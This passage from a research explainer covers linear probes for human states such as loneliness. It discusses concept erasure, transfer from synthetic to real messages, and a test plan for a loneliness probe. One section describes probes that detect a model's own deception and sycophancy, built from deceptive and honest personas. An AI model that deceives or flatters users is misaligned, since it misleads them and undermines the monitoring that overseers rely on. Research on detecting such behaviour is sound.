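where μ is the overall mean, Δμ is the difference of means, and w is the direction of the best linear classifier. It measures the concept along w and removes it along Δμ.

In the two-entry example of distress, Δμ is (1, 0) and w is (1, −0.8). LEACE therefore replaces the first entry with 0.8 times the second, plus a constant, which makes the averages equal. If we subtracted only the component along w, the averages would still differ, and a new probe could reach an AUROC of about 0.63. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary removal of a steering direction is equivalent to LEACE if the activations have a mean of zero and uncorrelated entries of equal variance, which isn't true in this example.

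A researcher can test a loneliness probe by erasing sadness from the model's representations and checking whether loneliness is still readable. If it is, the probe was not simply detecting sadness. *LEACE* also describes erasing a concept at every layer in turn, which reduces the risk that the model recovers it from an unedited layer.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a successful erasure can be misleading. A linear probe fitted to the same data as the eraser has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that result is not evidence that the erasure works on new data. A nonlinear probe may still recover the concept, and information can remain within groups even when the overall averages are equal.

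Loneliness can still be detectable among sad writers after erasure has equalised the average scores of lonely and other writers. Suppose 80% of lonely writers are sad, compared with 20% of the others, and sadness still adds 1 point to some score after the erasure. Sadness alone would make the average 0.6 points higher for lonely writers (0.8 − 0.2). For the averages to be equal, lonely writers must therefore score 0.6 points lower than equally sad writers who aren't lonely. He et al. found this kind of leakage in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. A researcher should therefore test whether loneliness is still detectable among sad and not-sad writers separately.

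### Averages or trained classifiers?

Sadeghi and Becker varied only the fitting method and found that the directions that work best for detection differ from those that work best for steering. This result doesn't show whether averages or classifiers would transfer better to a new context.

A difference of means might sometimes transfer better than a trained classifier, because the classifier uses more of the structure of its training data and so loses more when that structure changes. In the two-entry example, the classifier's advantage (an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.76) depends on the correlation between the entries. If that correlation is 0.8 in forum posts but 0 in helpline chats, the classifier falls to 0.71 on the chats, while the difference of means still scores 0.76. If the correlation hardly changes, the classifier remains better.

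*How well do truth probes generalise?* points out that supervised methods can find truth even when it isn't prominent in the activations, but that the labels push a probe towards what people would call true rather than what the model treats as true. A loneliness probe trained on annotators' labels could learn who *sounds* lonely. Methods that compare grouped statements, such as the possible answers to one question, can cancel out noise that the statements share. Matched pairs of messages would do this for loneliness.

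Until someone runs the comparison on a human state, it makes sense to fit both kinds of direction to the same texts and test both in the new setting.

### From synthetic messages to real ones

Many state probes are trained on text written by language models but would have to work on messages written by people. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested this transfer for conversations in which a chatbot's reply could lead to serious real-world harm. High stakes are a property of a situation, so they are closer to a need than to a feeling.

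GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training messages in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, varying the tone, length, style and language. A word-count classifier could label 88.9% of the training data correctly, and the researchers removed the messages with the most telltale words, such as "minor". They fitted probes to layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts and requests to chatbots.

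The researchers compared six ways of turning activations at many tokens into a single score: the average over all tokens, the last token, the highest-scoring token, the highest average over 40 consecutive tokens, and two weighted averages. One weighted average gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, and the other uses weights learned separately (an "attention" probe). The plain average and the two weighted averages did best, and the last token did consistently badly. All six are trained probes, so the plain average here is not a difference-of-means probe.

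The attention probe's AUROC was over 0.99 on new synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets, so its chance of ranking a high-stakes message below a low-stakes one rose from under 1% to about 8%. That is good transfer, and vocabulary doesn't explain it, because a classifier based on word counts did far worse on the outside data.

Asking Llama-3.3-70B whether the stakes were high worked better than the probe. The paper gives Llama's average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so the gap is either small or fairly large. But the probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses activations the chatbot has already produced. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using it as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a larger model.

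The best probe would not work well alone. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes messages, it caught 43% of high-stakes ones. In 10,000 messages, 100 of them high-stakes, it would raise 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test messages, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases. The study therefore tests whether a probe transfers to new kinds of text when the meaning of the label stays the same, but not whether it transfers to labels from another source, such as the people who wrote the messages.

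The average also hides the result that matters most here, which is that nearly all the prompted and fine-tuned models did better than the probes on social media posts about mental health. The probes raised false alarms on short posts such as "What's the schedule?", and the researchers don't know why the probes did so badly overall. Single words could also mislead them. The attention probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but no longer flagged it after the researchers deleted "emergency".

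### Does more varied training data help?

McKenzie and colleagues also trained probes on narrow parts of the synthetic data, such as a single language, tone or length, and tested them on the others. None of these restrictions significantly affected accuracy. Variety in tone or language may therefore matter less than we might expect, at least when one model writes all the messages.

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes. Probes trained first on synthetic messages and then on the new examples did better than probes trained only on the new examples, even with 256 of them. The synthetic messages made the training set much larger, so their variety may not explain the improvement.

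The comparisons of stated traits with natural conversations, and of appraisals with emotion labels, don't show whether more varied training data improves transfer, because other factors also differed.

### Persona coordinates

Another approach is to limit which directions a probe can use. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried this with probes for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Because these are behaviours of the model, the study applies to human states only by analogy.

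For deception, they told Llama 3.2-3B to answer ten questions as each of eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and a default assistant. The questions were about what to disclose, for instance when handing over a project with an awkward history. They averaged the activations at layer 14 over each persona's answers and subtracted the average over all personas. A principal component analysis then gave the main directions along which the personas differ, u_1, u_2 and u_3. Instead of the full activation h, a probe receives only three numbers:

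(h·u_1, h·u_2, h·u_3)

Activations in this model have 3,072 entries, while the training sets contained between 84 and 599 examples. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. It therefore has far more ways to pick up quirks of one dataset than a probe with three numbers does. Because all the personas answered the same questions, those three numbers should also depend less on topic.

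The first component separated deceptive from honest personas, and sycophantic from critical ones. It also detected the behaviours to some extent in ten other datasets without training on them. Probes trained on the components transferred better than probes trained on full activations for most pairs of datasets. The largest gains were on pairs where transfer had been poor, while some scores fell when training and test data came from the same dataset. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but badly between them, and persona components improved transfer between the groups.

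The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples. With 40, an AUROC of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.16, so many of the individual gains could be noise. The researchers also tried several families of deceptive personas, and if they chose among them by test performance, the results would look better than they should. The random comparison for the separate deception and sycophancy axes used only one direction, so it isn't a fair match for three persona components.

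To study loneliness, a researcher could replace the personas with characters who are lonely, contentedly alone, sad or sociable, and have each describe the same events. The researcher would need to check the components whenever the chatbot takes on a role, because *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait differently under different personas.

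### A test plan for loneliness

Loneliness is the feeling of having less company or closeness than one wants. It differs from being alone, which some people enjoy, and from sadness, which has many other causes. A dataset for a loneliness probe should therefore include people who are lonely but not especially sad, sad but not lonely, and happily alone. A researcher could ask several hundred people to write about their week to a friend, a relative, a colleague and a chatbot, and then report privately how lonely they had felt. Forum posts with similar self-reports could be added. The probe should use activations averaged over the message's tokens, rather than those just before a reply.

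**Probes should be tested on whole topics, relationships and sources left out of training.** For example, a researcher could train on messages about everything except bereavement, then test on messages about bereavement. They could do the same with messages to colleagues, then with forum posts. No writer should appear in both training and test data. Random splits aren't enough, as the failed probe for a lasting emotional state showed. If the AUROC falls close to 0.5 in a left-out setting but a new probe trained there does well, the information is present but the original direction doesn't generalise. If the new probe also fails, the messages may not reveal who is lonely. A test with 200 lonely writers and 200 others would give a margin of error of about 0.05 around an AUROC of 0.7.

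To check whether a probe relies on keywords, the researcher drops every message with words such as "lonely", "alone" or "isolated", much as the keyword-free vignettes did for emotions, and trains a word-count classifier on the rest. If the probe does no better than this classifier in the left-out settings, that is evidence against a general representation. A stricter test uses pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. For example, "I was sorry to be alone and glad when they came" suggests loneliness, but "I was glad to be alone and sorry when they came" doesn't. A probe that gives both the same score is responding to the words rather than to what the sentence means.

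The dataset for a loneliness probe should include lonely and non-lonely writers who describe lonely and non-lonely people, in all four combinations. Someone who writes "My father hasn't had a visitor since the funeral" may not be lonely themselves. If the score rises as much for a lonely father as for a lonely writer, the probe detects loneliness as a subject rather than the writer's state. It might still help a chatbot notice the subject, but it shouldn't be used to measure the user's loneliness.

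A probe trained on annotators' labels could pass all these tests and still detect only who sounds lonely. To check for this, the researcher should compare the probe's scores with what writers privately reported, separately for sad writers and those who aren't sad. If the scores agree with the annotators but not with the writers, that would be evidence against the probe having found a representation of felt loneliness. Human readers and a prompted language model should attempt the same task. If they can't identify the lonely writers either, the probe may have failed only because the text lacks the information.

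An intervention can then test whether the model uses the same loneliness direction in both settings. The researcher computes the direction as a difference of means from messages to friends and adds it to the activations for messages to a chatbot. The measure should be something the chatbot does, such as asking whom the user can talk to, rather than how often it writes "lonely". The researcher compares the effect with those of a sadness direction, random directions with the same side effect, and a loneliness direction built from messages to chatbots. If only the direction built from messages to chatbots changes the replies, the model uses a different direction in that setting. If the sadness direction works just as well, the effect isn't specific to loneliness. If no direction works, the model may encode loneliness without using it, or use it in a form that adding one direction can't change.
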